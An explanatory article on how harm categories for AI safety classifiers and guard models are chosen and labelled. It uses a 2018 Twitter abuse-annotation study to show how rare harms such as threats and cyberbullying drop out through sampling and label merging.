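# Crowdsourced harm categories for AI safety classifiers: what Twitter abuse labelling shows about lost rare harms

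## How harm categories reach a safety classifier

A safety classifier is a program that estimates whether a text is harmful, and often what kind of harm it contains. On a social network, a moderation classifier marks posts for removal or human review. A guard model checks the prompts that users send to a language model and the answers that come back. A refusal classifier is one whose output decides whether an AI system answers or declines. Classifiers that name the kind of harm need a harm taxonomy, which is a list of harm categories with their definitions. A company can write the list from its own policy, a standards body can publish one for everybody, or researchers can give a long list to paid annotators and keep the labels that the annotators manage to use.

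Guard models check a language model's input and output. At the input, according to *SalamahBench* (2026), a guard classifies the prompt as safe, controversial or unsafe and may add a harm category. At the output, it reads either the finished answer or each token (a word or piece of a word) as the language model produces it. The operator decides what happens next. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open guard model, lists the options as allowing, blocking, logging, rerouting or escalating the request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a softer form of refusal. When a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which has less biological capability.

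### One message, from input to verdict

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) describe a safety classifier with seven categories, C1 to C7. It computes a separate score between 0 and 1 for each category, and each category has its own threshold, 0.5 unless the operator changes it. Suppose a user writes: "My ex changed her email password. How do I get in, and where does she live now?" With scores made up for illustration, C7 (nonviolent crime, including cybercrime) gets 0.93, C5 (private information, including the exposure of personal details) gets 0.71, and the other five stay below 0.2. Two scores pass their thresholds, so the classifier outputs the word "unsafe" followed by C7 and C5 with their scores. If no score had passed, it would have output only the word "safe".

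This is a multi-label design, because one message can belong to several categories at once. Annotation can also be multi-label or single-label. When a message involves both cybercrime and private information, multi-label annotation lets a person tick both, but single-label annotation makes them choose one, so the record omits the other.

A traditional classifier learns to score text from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers collect thousands of safe and unsafe texts, labelled under a written policy, and train the classifier on them. The classifier has to infer the policy's boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common, because it does not receive the policy as input, so it also learns any mistakes in the labels. Newer models, including gpt-oss-safeguard, take the written policy as input each time they judge a text, so developers can revise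 it without retraining. However, OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers and passes only the content they select to the slower model, so the slower model may never check a harm that the small classifiers miss.

### From collected items to a deployed classifier

Building a working classifier from raw text takes seven steps. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe most of them for the moderation system they built at OpenAI.

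1. Collect items. Markov and colleagues drew user traffic at random, then chose what to label from three streams: random items, items that the current model scored as likely harmful, and items with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain.
2. Offer labels. The developers write categories and definitions and fix the unit of annotation, meaning what the annotator judges at one time: a tweet, an answer, a whole conversation.
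3. Gather judgments. The annotators may be crowd workers, trained staff or a language model. Cruz Filho and colleagues had an existing guard, Llama Guard 3, label about 97,000 prompts.
4. Combine the judgments. Several annotators see the same item and disagree. The usual remedy, as Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, note, is a majority vote.
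5. Revise the label list. Developers split, merge or remove labels in the light of the judgments. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, cut seven labels to four after studying which ones crowd workers used and confused.
6. Train the classifier on the labelled items.
7. Deploy it. New traffic then supplies new items, and the process starts again.

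Some developers instead start with written rules. The HaloGuard team generated training examples from a rulebook of 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories. Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In this approach, a category exists because someone wrote it down, however rarely it appears in traffic.

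### Rare harms and serious harms

Prevalence is the share of all items that belong to a category. Severity is how bad the harm is when it occurs. A rare harm can be severe. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so a random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain about four involving self-harm and two involving hateful threats. The team still trained the model to report hateful threats separately from other hateful content because of the severity of such threats, and did the same for sexual content involving minors and for extremely graphic violence.

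Recall is the share of truly harmful items that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A hypothetical classifier that catches 450 of those 500 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,500 has a recall of 90%. But it also raises 9,995 false alarms, so its precision is 450 out of 10,445, or about 4%. A program that labelled every message safe would be right 99.95% of the time and have a recall of zero.

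The number of false alarms worth accepting depends on how severe the harm could be. Because misuse of biology could be catastrophic, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. A later update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

A classifier can have high overall recall and still miss an entire category of harm. If a test set holds 10,000 harmful items and 40 of them belong to a rare category, missing all 40 lowers recall by only 0.4 percentage points. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which tested guard models against real platforms' safety policies, found large differences in performance between risk categories, and precision well above recall across domains.

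### Measuring agreement

Developers who let annotators shape a taxonomy need to know whether the annotators agree. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. With rare harms it is nearly worthless, as an invented case shows. Two annotators each judge 1,000 messages:

| | Annotator B: harmful | Annotator B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
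| Annotator A: harmful | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Annotator A: harmless | 8 | 982 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

They agree on 984 messages, or 98.4%. Yet at least one of them flagged 18 messages, and they agreed on only two of those.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a critical analysis of such measures, gives the formula, here with pe for the chance term:

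kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the observed agreement, 0.984, and pe is the agreement expected by chance. Each annotator calls 1% of messages harmful, so by chance both would say "harmful" in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases and "harmless" in 0.99 × 0.99, which makes pe 0.9802. Kappa is then (0.984 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

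*Biostatistics*, a guide to two-by-two tables, gives a medical example in which two imaging methods sorted 187 suspected tumours into benign and malignant. They agreed on only 56.1% of them, and kappa is also 0.19. A pair with higher percentage agreement can even have a lower kappa. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) describes a family of guard models for images and text, one of which was trained to predict the verdicts of other guards. That model matched Llama Guard 4 in 90.24% of cases with a kappa of 0.753, and Qwen3Guard in only 86.84% with a higher kappa of 0.773.

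*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa is highly sensitive to prevalence and that its values cannot be reliably compared across studies. Markov and colleagues audited their annotators more directly, using a sample that concentrated on the rare cases. For each category, an auditor judged ten items that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the model had scored above 50%. The team then computed F1, which combines precision and recall.

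### Three ways to lose a harm

A harm can disappear between the first step and the last in three ways, and the damage differs.

One kind of loss is a lost name, where a category leaves the list but its examples stay in the data under a broader harm label. Cruz Filho and colleagues started from the 12 hazards of AILuminate, a public standard from the industry consortium MLCommons, and grouped them into seven categories. They merged the child sexual abuse and weapons hazards into larger categories because there was too little public training data for each. Child sexual abuse material now shares the code C3 with adult pornography.

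Another is missing examples, where no item of that kind ever enters the data. The last is a false harmless label, where the items are in the data but their final label is "normal" or "safe".

The difference matters because many operators want only a verdict of safe or unsafe. *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish safety benchmark, describes this binary decision as the primary objective in deployment, and *Safety-Flag* (2026) reduces seven benchmarks with different labels to one decision, flag or do not flag. Each category has a value (y₁, y₂ and so on) that is 1 if an item belongs to the category and 0 if it does not. The item is unsafe if any value is 1, so the verdict is the maximum of the values. Merging two categories replaces their two values with the larger one, which leaves the maximum unchanged, so every item that counted as unsafe still does.

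Confusing two harm categories doesn't change the verdict, because either category would get the item flagged. In one test, the SafeAtlas-VL guard named the right category for 76.7% of the harmful items, and its most frequent error was to label unfair content as toxic.

Removing a category without reassigning its cases creates false harmless labels, because an item marked 1 only in that category now has a maximum of 0. Guards that build their verdict from category predictions, as *GLiGuard* (2026) does, face the same risk when they run, since a harm that no remaining category covers may go undetected.

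Even after a clean merger, an operator cannot set a stricter threshold for child abuse material than for pornography if both arrive as C3. The operator also cannot measure recall on child abuse material without relabelling the test data. The HaloGuard report similarly criticises coarse taxonomies for making rare failures hard to cover and diagnose.

A safety classifier can sometimes recognise a harm missing from its training data because it resembles harms that are included. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, removed four topics from the training data of a safe/unsafe classifier and tested it on those topics. F1 rose from 98.7 to 100.0 for violence, fell from 89.9 to 88.9 for fraud, stayed at 98.9 for disinformation, and fell from 87.3 to 62.2 for copyright violations. A likely explanation is that violence and fraud resemble topics that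 remained in the training data, such as hate speech and cyberattacks, while a request to reproduce a protected text looks like an ordinary request. The results give little assurance about harms that look innocent, and a developer whose test data lack the same harm will not find out whether the classifier misses it.

A false harmless label is worse, because training then lowers the classifier's score for that harm and anything similar. If the test labels come from the same annotators, each miss is also scored as correct. Even careful annotation can lead to false harmless labels when the labels are reused for a different task. The BeaverTails dataset labels pairs of questions and answers, and *CourtGuard* (2026) points out that a harmful question paired with a refusal can correctly be labelled safe. A classifier trained on the questions alone with those labels would learn that the harmful question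 is safe.

There is some case for letting annotators' behaviour decide which harms a classifier can recognise. In *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet*, Longpre, Biderman and colleagues (2024) complain that developers often take harm taxonomies from existing benchmarks, and recommend empirical observation and studies with real users. A category that people cannot apply consistently also yields inconsistent training data, however important it seems in theory. But annotators may leave a label unused because the harm is rare in the sample, the label's definition is unclear, or a single tweet cannot show the harm. A low count does not distinguish between these causes or measure the harm's severity.

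## How a 2018 Twitter study cut seven abuse labels to four

Founta and colleagues published their study in June 2018. The nine researchers, from four universities and the company laboratory Telefonica Research, wanted a large set of tweets with reliable abuse labels. They expected crowd workers to struggle to distinguish similar kinds of abuse, such as hate speech and offensive language. Abuse was also rare. They estimated that it made up between 0.1% and 3% of tweets, depending on the label. Finally, each extra judgment on a tweet would use money that could have paid for labelling another one.

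To deal with the confusion, the team planned to shorten the list of labels before paying for full-scale annotation. Workers would first label a few hundred tweets using a long list. The researchers would then check which labels the workers used and which they mixed up, cut the list, and test the shorter version. They published the procedure and their annotation platform's code so that other teams could repeat the process.

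### Earlier Twitter datasets

Founta and colleagues complained that earlier researchers used the names of different kinds of abuse interchangeably, or picked labels without explaining why. Some used a few popular labels and assumed these covered everything else. Others put several kinds of abuse under one label.

The complaint is only partly fair. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People*, labelled 16,914 tweets as racist, sexist or neither. They searched Twitter for slurs and for terms that tended to attract hate, including the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants drew sexist comments. They labelled the tweets themselves and asked an outside annotator to review the results. They also published 11 criteria for deciding whether a tweet is offensive, such as whether it uses a racial slur, seeks to silence a minority or defends xenophobia. They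 derived some of these from Peggy McIntosh's writing on white privilege. Readers can therefore see why a tweet got its label, but not why the labels cover only racism and sexism. The data were also narrow, because all 1,972 racist tweets came from nine users.

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, defended their choice of labels at more length. They used three: hate speech, offensive language that is not hate speech, and neither. People use offensive words when they quote rap lyrics or chat with friends, and a dataset that counts all of this as hate speech wrongly labels many of them as hate speakers. Several countries also punish hate speech by law, so the distinction has legal and moral weight. This is a reason to have a separate category, and counting annotators' votes could not have supplied it. The team collected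 tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a public list of words that internet users had identified as hate speech, and had at least three crowd workers label each one. The majority label was hate speech for only 5% of the tweets and offensive language for 76%.

In *Mean Birds*, Chatzakou, Kourtellis and colleagues (2017) labelled users instead of single tweets. Workers saw a batch of five to ten tweets that one user had posted close together, and decided whether the user was normal, aggressive, a bully or a spammer. Users counted as aggressive if they had posted at least one tweet meant to harm or insult, and as bullies if they had posted two or more such tweets on the same topic against someone who might not easily be able to defend themselves. The researchers used batches because an aggressive tweet can seem normal on its own but count as bullying when read with the tweets around it. They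 tried several batch sizes, and workers agreed with each other most often when a batch had five to ten tweets.

Five of the six people who wrote *Mean Birds* also worked on the 2018 study. They already had a method for showing workers repeated behaviour, but the new study went back to showing them single tweets.

The 2018 team also reviewed a harassment dataset by Golbeck and colleagues. Its trained coders had separate labels for threats and for "the very worst" content. The new study's starting list included neither label.

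### The seven labels

The team began with the labels that researchers had used most often. They put together the definitions from the papers behind those labels and from two dictionaries, one of general English and one of law. Workers had to confirm that they had read the definitions before they started. In short, these were:

| Label | Definition, shortened |
|---|---|
| Offensive | Profanity or very rude language, with hurtful words that insult a particular person or group |
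| Abusive | Very rude or hurtful language with profanity, which can demean someone or something or show intense emotion |
| Hateful | Hatred, humiliation or insult aimed at a person or group because of attributes such as race, religion, disability or gender |
| Aggressive | Overt, angry and often violent interaction, intended to harm or upset people who find it harmful or unwanted |
| Cyberbullying | Force, threats or coercion that abuse, embarrass, intimidate or dominate others online, typically in a repeated way |
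| Spam | Advertising, phishing, malicious links and other unwanted information, usually repeated |
| Normal | Everything that fits none of the other labels |

The team's published definitions overlap a good deal. A tweet that swears at a politician fits both Offensive and Abusive, and if it is angry enough, it also fits Aggressive. A tweet that curses a late train fits Abusive even though it insults nobody. Workers who gave the same tweet different labels may therefore have understood the definitions correctly.

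Cyberbullying is the only label whose definition mentions threats. It's also the only kind of abuse on the list that typically involves repetition, which a worker looking at one tweet can't see.

The "normal" label means only that no other label applies, so removing another label causes its tweets to be wrongly marked as harmless unless one of the remaining labels covers them.

### Collecting the tweets

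The researchers collected 32 million tweets from 30 March to 9 April 2017 through a free Twitter service that supplied 1% of all traffic. They filtered out spam, non-English tweets, retweets that added nothing new, and tweets with hardly any text, such as a bare link or image.

A random sample of what remained would have contained little abuse. The team therefore used boosted sampling, and a tweet had to pass two tests to enter the boosted part:

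- A program called TextBlob, which scores the sentiment of a text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), had to give it less than −0.7.
- It had to contain at least one word from either of two lists of offensive terms, one of them Hatebase.

A tweet that read "I know where your daughter goes to school" would fail the second test because none of its words is offensive. It could reach the annotators only through the random part.

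Picking tweets by hate words alone biases a dataset, so the researchers mixed boosted tweets with random ones. They drew 300 tweets for experiments with the labels, about a third of them boosted, and 80,000 for the final annotation, with 10,000 boosted and 70,000 random. This improved on the datasets of Waseem and Hovy and of Davidson and colleagues, who had found all their tweets through search terms or word lists.

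### Three rounds with 300 tweets

The workers came from CrowdFlower, an online task platform. Pay started at five cents for ten tweets, and the team planned to adjust it as the early rounds went on. The rounds looked like this:

| Round | Tweets | Judgments per tweet | Labels | Boosted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300 | 5 | 7 | 33% |
| Second | 88 of the 300 | 10 to 20 | 7 | 92% |
| Validation | the same 300 | 5 | 4 | 33% |
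| Final | 80,000 | 5 | 4 | 12.5% |

In the first round, workers labelled each tweet normal, spam or inappropriate. If they chose inappropriate, a second panel listed the five kinds of abuse, and they could tick more than one. They could also choose "other" and type their own category.

Workers could name a harm missing from the researchers' list only by typing it in the text box. Founta and colleagues do not report how many workers used the box or what they wrote. The answers might have been few or useless, or they might have pointed to a missing category such as threats. Readers therefore can't tell whether workers tried to add labels, although the study does show how their choices removed some.

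In the first round, 53% of judgments were Normal and 15% were Spam. Among the abuse labels, workers chose Offensive and Abusive most often, then Hateful and Aggressive, and rarely chose Cyberbullying. At least four of the five workers chose the same label for many tweets, but the researchers noticed that most of this agreement could be about normal tweets and spam. They also found that five opinions per tweet were too few to study how the kinds of abuse overlapped.

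For the second round, the researchers kept only the 88 tweets that workers had clearly judged inappropriate. Each got at least ten new judgments and usually about twenty, far more than in the earlier datasets. The extra judgments exposed a problem that the first round had hidden. Workers who agreed that a tweet was inappropriate mostly disagreed about what kind of abuse it was, and cyberbullying was never the majority label.

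The percentages in the table imply that about 81 of these 88 tweets came from the boosted sample and only seven from the random one. The original 300 tweets included roughly 100 boosted and 200 random ones, so workers had clearly judged about four in five of the boosted tweets inappropriate, and about one in thirty of the random ones. The team's evidence on how well workers can tell kinds of abuse apart therefore comes almost entirely from tweets with an offensive word and a very negative tone. Tweets that had divided workers over whether they were inappropriate did not reach the second round.

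### From seven labels to four

After the second round, the researchers merged Offensive, Abusive and Aggressive, whose votes overlapped, into a single Abusive label. They dropped Cyberbullying, mainly because workers had so rarely chosen it. They kept Hateful, which workers sometimes confused with other labels but which did not correlate closely with any of them. That left four labels: Abusive, Hateful, Normal and Spam.

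Yet Chatzakou and colleagues had cited a 2014 survey in which about half of young social media users reported being bullied online.

To name the merged category, the team ran a separate annotation campaign with each of the three old names, got similar results, and chose Abusive. They did not publish a new definition for the wider category. The old definition of Abusive specified profanity, while the definition of Aggressive did not. If workers still saw the old Abusive definition, they would have had trouble placing a hostile tweet without a swear word.

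In the validation round, workers relabelled the original 300 tweets with the four remaining labels. At least four of the five workers now agreed on almost 70% of the tweets. Hateful received nearly 7% of the judgments, and the researchers concluded that they could not eliminate it, though they stated no minimum share for keeping a label.

Agreement rose partly because merging labels removed some disagreements by definition. Suppose three workers call a tweet Offensive and two call it Aggressive. Once those labels are merged, all five agree, although nobody has changed their mind. The researchers acknowledged that they had given the workers a simpler task. They had also chosen the four labels after studying votes on these same tweets, so the round could not test how well the labels would suit new ones. They said that limited time and money restrict such a process to a handful of rounds.

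### Annotating 80,000 tweets

For the final round, the team moved the task to its own platform but still recruited workers through CrowdFlower. Five judgments on each of 80,000 tweets, or 400,000 in total, would have cost $2,000 at the starting rate of half a cent each.

At least four of the five workers agreed on 55.9% of the tweets. Three agreed on another 36.6%, and on the remaining 7.5% the leading label had only two votes. Founta and colleagues call this very strong agreement and consider their results robust. But Normal and Spam together made up more than 80% of the judgments, and the team did not report agreement for each label or a chance-corrected measure such as kappa. The 55.9% could therefore hide frequent disagreement about hateful tweets, just as the first round's figures had hidden disagreement about kinds of abuse.

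Abusive received 11% of the judgments and Hateful 7.5%. Much of this came from boosting. To show the effect, the researchers compared 10,000 boosted tweets with 10,000 random ones, and reported that abusive and hateful content in the random sample came to only about 4%. The numbers fit if the 4% is a share of both samples combined, which would mean that about 8% of the judgments on random tweets were abusive or hateful, and about 92% of those on boosted tweets. If it were a share of the random sample alone, random tweets would have contributed 3.5 percentage points to the overall 18.5%. The boosted tweets were an eighth of the data and could have added 12.5 points at most, leaving the sum 2.5 points short of the total.

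The annotators came from 114 countries, but 48% were Venezuelan. Another 9.8% were American, 6.3% Egyptian and 4% Indian. People from the top ten countries supplied 81.2% of all annotations. Two thirds of the annotators were men, about a third were between 18 and 24, and 57.7% reported an income below €10,000 a year.

All the tweets were in English, and whether an English phrase is an insult, a joke or a threat often depends on local usage. The researchers did not compare the labels that annotators from different countries gave, so the effect of the annotator pool on the results is unknown.

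### The file that other researchers use

The published study describes 80,000 tweets, but the released file has about 100,000. In April 2018, two months before the study appeared, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Deprecated Dataset for "Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior"*, described the file as an updated version of the original dataset. The European Commission funded the work through a project on security and privacy for the protection of minors, for whom the missing cyberbullying label matters a great deal.

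Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HATECHECK*, a set of tests for hate speech classifiers, name the dataset as one of three that researchers in the field use widely. They obtained the full text of 99,996 tweets and counted the labels. Their proportions differ from those in the study:

| Label | Study of 80,000 tweets: share of judgments | Released file: share of tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 59% | 53.9% |
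| Spam | 22.5% | 14.0% |
| Abusive | 11% | 27.2% |
| Hateful | 7.5% | 5.0% |

The two columns differ because they measure different things, not because the labels changed over time or either count is wrong. The study counts every worker's judgment, while the file gives each tweet only the label with the most votes. If one of five workers labelled each tweet hateful and the other four labelled it normal, Hateful would have 20% of the judgments but no tweets.

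The tweets differ too. If roughly 11% of the original 80,000 had the label Abusive, about 18,000 of the other 20,000 would also need it to reach the released total. That could happen if most of the added tweets were boosted, and the researchers had written that they planned to add more boosted data. But in an earlier version of the paper, Founta and colleagues already described 100,000 tweets, only a tenth of them boosted, and put abusive and hateful judgments at a little under half of the total. The release notes do not explain where the extra tweets came from. Anyone who wants to know how many abusive examples a classifier learned from has to count them in its training file rather than rely on the published percentages.

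A fuller release, *Restricted Dataset for "Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior"* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2020), gives each tweet's text, its winning label and the number of votes for that label, but omits the votes for other labels. If three workers called a tweet normal and two called it hateful, the file lists it as Normal with three votes, and a user can't tell whether the other two workers chose hateful, abusive or spam.

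The 2020 release also includes an index of repeated texts. The team had meant to remove plain retweets, but about 8,000 entries repeat the text of another entry because of retweeting. Researchers studying label quality can use these repeats to check directly whether the same words received the same label each time.

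## Which examples annotators see, and which harms never appear

Founta and colleagues settled on their four labels using a pilot of 300 tweets, about 200 of them random. They estimated that abuse could make up as little as 0.1% of tweets. A harm that rare would probably not have appeared among the random tweets, and workers can't choose a label for something they never see.

### What 200 random tweets can show

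Take a harm that occurs in one tweet in 1,000. Each random tweet has a 0.999 chance of being free of it, so the chance that all 200 are free of it is 0.999^200, or about 82%. The chance of at least one example is therefore:

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18

The researchers looked at how often workers used each label, so a single example would hardly have been enough to keep one. The chance of three or more examples was about 0.1%. The table gives the same calculation for other harms. Its last row uses the rate at which Markov and colleagues found hateful threats in prompts to OpenAI's models.

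| Prevalence | Expected examples in 200 | Chance of at least one | Random items needed for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6 | 99.8% | about 100 |
| 1% | 2 | 87% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% | about 3,000 |
| 0.017% | 0.03 | 3% | about 17,600 |

Finding no examples of a harm in a sample of 200 tweets shows, with 95% confidence, only that its prevalence is below about 1.5%. This limit is the p that solves (1 − p)^200 = 0.05, the prevalence at which a sample of that size would contain no examples 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer.

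On a large platform, that ceiling allows a very large number of harmful posts. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) randomly sampled the roughly 375 million tweets posted on 21 September 2022. A harm found in just under 1.5% of that day's tweets could have accounted for more than five million of them.

The HateDay team labelled 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages and four countries. The Indian sample contained the most hateful tweets, 430, while the Kenyan sample contained only 31. None of those 31 expressed religious hatred, but by the same calculation, it could still make up as much as 9% of hate speech in Kenyan tweets. A team that divides a rare harm into narrower categories needs more examples of that harm before finding none in a category is good evidence that the category is rare.

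The 2018 study's final round included 70,000 random tweets, in which a harm found in 0.1% of tweets would appear about 70 times. But by then the researchers had already settled on four labels, so a worker who came across such a harm had to choose one of them.

### What boosting by swear words leaves out

Founta and colleagues added tweets that had a very negative tone and at least one word from a list of offensive words. They judged that the data would otherwise contain too little abuse to produce any important results.

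Boosting adds more examples of the harms that people express with swear words. Suppose that calm threats, such as "We know what time you leave the house", are as common on Twitter as threats full of swearing. The boosted part of the sample may contain many of the threats with swearing, but it will contain none of the calm ones. Workers' label counts will then make threats with swearing look common and calm threats look negligible, although the whole difference comes from the selection rule.

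The researchers had also removed tweets with hardly any text, so annotators were unlikely to see harms done mainly by posting a picture, such as sharing an intimate photo without consent.

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) measured how much hate speech contains no listed word, using the same two word lists as the 2018 study. The 2018 data contained 10.4 hateful tweets without a listed word for every 100 with one. Rahman and colleagues' own dataset, built without a word filter, contained 14.6. The true figure may be higher, because they selected tweets using classifiers trained on earlier datasets, several of which came from keyword searches.

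They put the figure at zero for the keyword-based datasets, including Waseem and Hovy's. That is doubtful, because Waseem and Hovy's search terms included a cooking show's hashtag, and a sexist tweet about the show need not contain a slur.

Rahman and colleagues then trained three classifiers on their own data. The best, which used the language model BERT, caught 65 of the 119 hateful test tweets that contained a listed word, but only four of the 15 that did not. The other two caught one and two of those 15. Fifteen tweets are too few for a precise estimate, but all three classifiers did much worse on hateful tweets that contained no listed word.

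Datasets can also miss particular targets of hate. In two thirds of the languages and countries that Tonneau and colleagues studied, political hatred was much more prevalent in real tweets than in academic datasets. Classifiers did better where the targets in the academic data more closely matched those in real tweets, with a correlation of 0.76. The amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with performance. Correlations across twelve cases can't establish a cause, but these suggest that adding tweets of the usual kind won't make up for the missing kinds.

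The same study found that average precision, a summary of precision across all levels of recall, was 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. Part of that drop comes from how rare hate is in random tweets, because a classifier that ranked tweets at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful tweets, which averaged 0.7% in the random samples.

### Active learning

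In active learning, a classifier helps to choose the examples that people label next. Markov and colleagues tested how much this helps with rare harms. They trained a model on 6,000 labelled public texts, used it to score 500,000 texts from OpenAI's live traffic, picked about 2,000 for labelling, and retrained the model with the new labels. They did this three times, once with active learning and once with purely random picks. The selected texts contained these shares of harm:

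| Category | Random picks | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% |

At these rates, 6,000 labelled texts would include about two hateful threats with random picks and about 40 with active learning.

The method works only as well as the current model's scores. If the model gives the calm threat about the victim's house a score near zero, the threat looks neither harmful nor uncertain, so only random sampling can find it. A team also can't rank texts by a category it hasn't thought of. Markov and colleagues also kept a random stream, but for harms the model misses, that stream has the same problem as the 200-tweet pilot.

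Rahman and colleagues found that choosing the tweets most likely to be hateful for labelling worked better than choosing those the model was least certain about, especially with a small budget. Starting from five hateful and five harmless tweets, active learning found about 80% of the hateful tweets in their dataset while using half of the labels. But the search covered only tweets that other classifiers had already selected as possibly hateful, so the 80% doesn't account for hateful tweets that those classifiers missed.

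Teams can sample risky items more often and still estimate prevalence correctly if they record each item's chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and a small constant keeps that chance above zero for every item. When the team calculates prevalence, an item that was ten times as likely to be selected as another counts a tenth as much.

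In three policy areas, this produced samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. A harm that the risk model misses still counts toward the estimate, although the estimate may then depend on a few heavily weighted items. Dobi and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for very rare violations have wide margins of error. The 2018 study reported its label shares without this kind of weighting, so they depend on how many boosted tweets the researchers chose to add.

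### Targeted collection and red-teaming

Targeted collection starts with a named harm and looks for examples of it. *SafeAtlas-VL* searched for images under 55 narrow headings but labelled them with 15 broader harm categories. A narrow kind of harm can therefore be in the training data even if it has no label of its own.

*Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that starts from known examples. At Google, the team linked ads that had similar images and landing pages, marked the ones that people had judged offensive, and used a program to spread that mark to closely connected ads. They then used the enlarged set to find borderline cases for training. This method finds ads that look alike even when their wording differs, but it misses offensive ads that resemble none of the first examples.

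They also sampled ads that Google's existing filters had rejected. If they had used only ads that reached users, the new model would have had no examples of the offensive material that the old filters caught. Any dataset collected from a moderated platform can have the same gap.

Red-teaming means asking people to find inputs that make a system fail. A tester who thinks of stalking can write calm threats even if none has appeared in the traffic. But the results depend on what the testers think of. Markov and colleagues had other OpenAI staff test new models before release, and the two problems the team reported were both false alarms. The model gave high hate scores to texts with a "#" sign and to harmless phrases containing words such as "black", as in "I hate black cats!" The team considered red-teaming effective but said that its own process would not scale.

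### Synthetic examples

When a team can't find examples of a harm, a language model can write them. Markov and colleagues prompted GPT-3 using templates with randomly chosen details. In one prompt, they asked for a forum post about self-harm by a teenage girl's friend that included the word "camera" but not the phrase "self-harm". This gave them a first set of examples for training the model and the annotators. For categories that stayed rare after several rounds of active learning, they showed GPT-3 real examples and asked for more.

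They also measured what different kinds of data added. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine precision and recall on live traffic:

| Training data | Self-harm | Hateful content | Extremely graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public texts | 0.063 | 0.417 | 0.165 |
| The same plus 69,000 synthetic texts | 0.086 | 0.551 | 0.093 |
| The same plus 60,000 labelled texts from live traffic | 0.621 | 0.843 | 0.443 |

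The synthetic texts improved the model's score on hateful content, barely improved it on self-harm and made it worse on graphic violence. The team had written many of these texts to correct a specific bias in hate detection, which may explain the difference. Real traffic improved all three scores far more. In a separate test, the team added unchecked synthetic text, twice the size of its labelled dataset, and the model got worse.

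*Backprompting* (2025) points out, though, that only a few companies hold large collections of real prompts and responses, and that they keep these private. It proposes taking labelled texts, generating a prompt that could have produced each one, and feeding those prompts to a language model to get new texts in a realistic style. People then label a small part of the output.

*Fence* (2026) addresses the same problem with two models, one that writes examples and another that tries to tell them apart from real ones. Both methods need some real or labelled examples to start with, and there are none for a harm that never appeared in the data.

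Developers can generate examples from a written definition instead of collecting them. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) gave definitions of risks to 74 open language models, which wrote pairs of similarly worded texts, one risky and one harmless. The pairs should teach a guard model to look beyond individual words. This method could produce thousands of calm threats, but only after someone has added calm threats to the list of risks.

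That decision may require knowledge of a particular setting. *GRAID* (2025) notes that guard models often have to catch attacks specific to one field, which public datasets don't cover and which may not look harmful in other fields.

### Thin categories in guard-model data

Some recent guard datasets include a category for a rare harm but have very few examples of it. The training set for *SafeVision* (2025), an image guard, has 324,322 sexual images and 250 self-harm images. The test set has only 15 self-harm images, so each one the guard misses lowers measured recall for that category by almost seven percentage points.

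Developers can rebalance the data after collecting it. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), only 3.6% of the training pairs were harmful, and ordinary training worked poorly. The paper compares that baseline with five remedies, including repeating harmful examples, discarding harmless ones and giving more weight to errors on harmful examples. *DT-Guard* (2026) limits the most common of nine risk types so that they don't crowd out the rare ones.

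These remedies only reuse examples a team already has. When Kumar and colleagues repeated their few offensive ads, they saw little benefit, and the repetition often magnified labelling mistakes. Repeating the 250 self-harm images would not add any new kinds of self-harm to the data.

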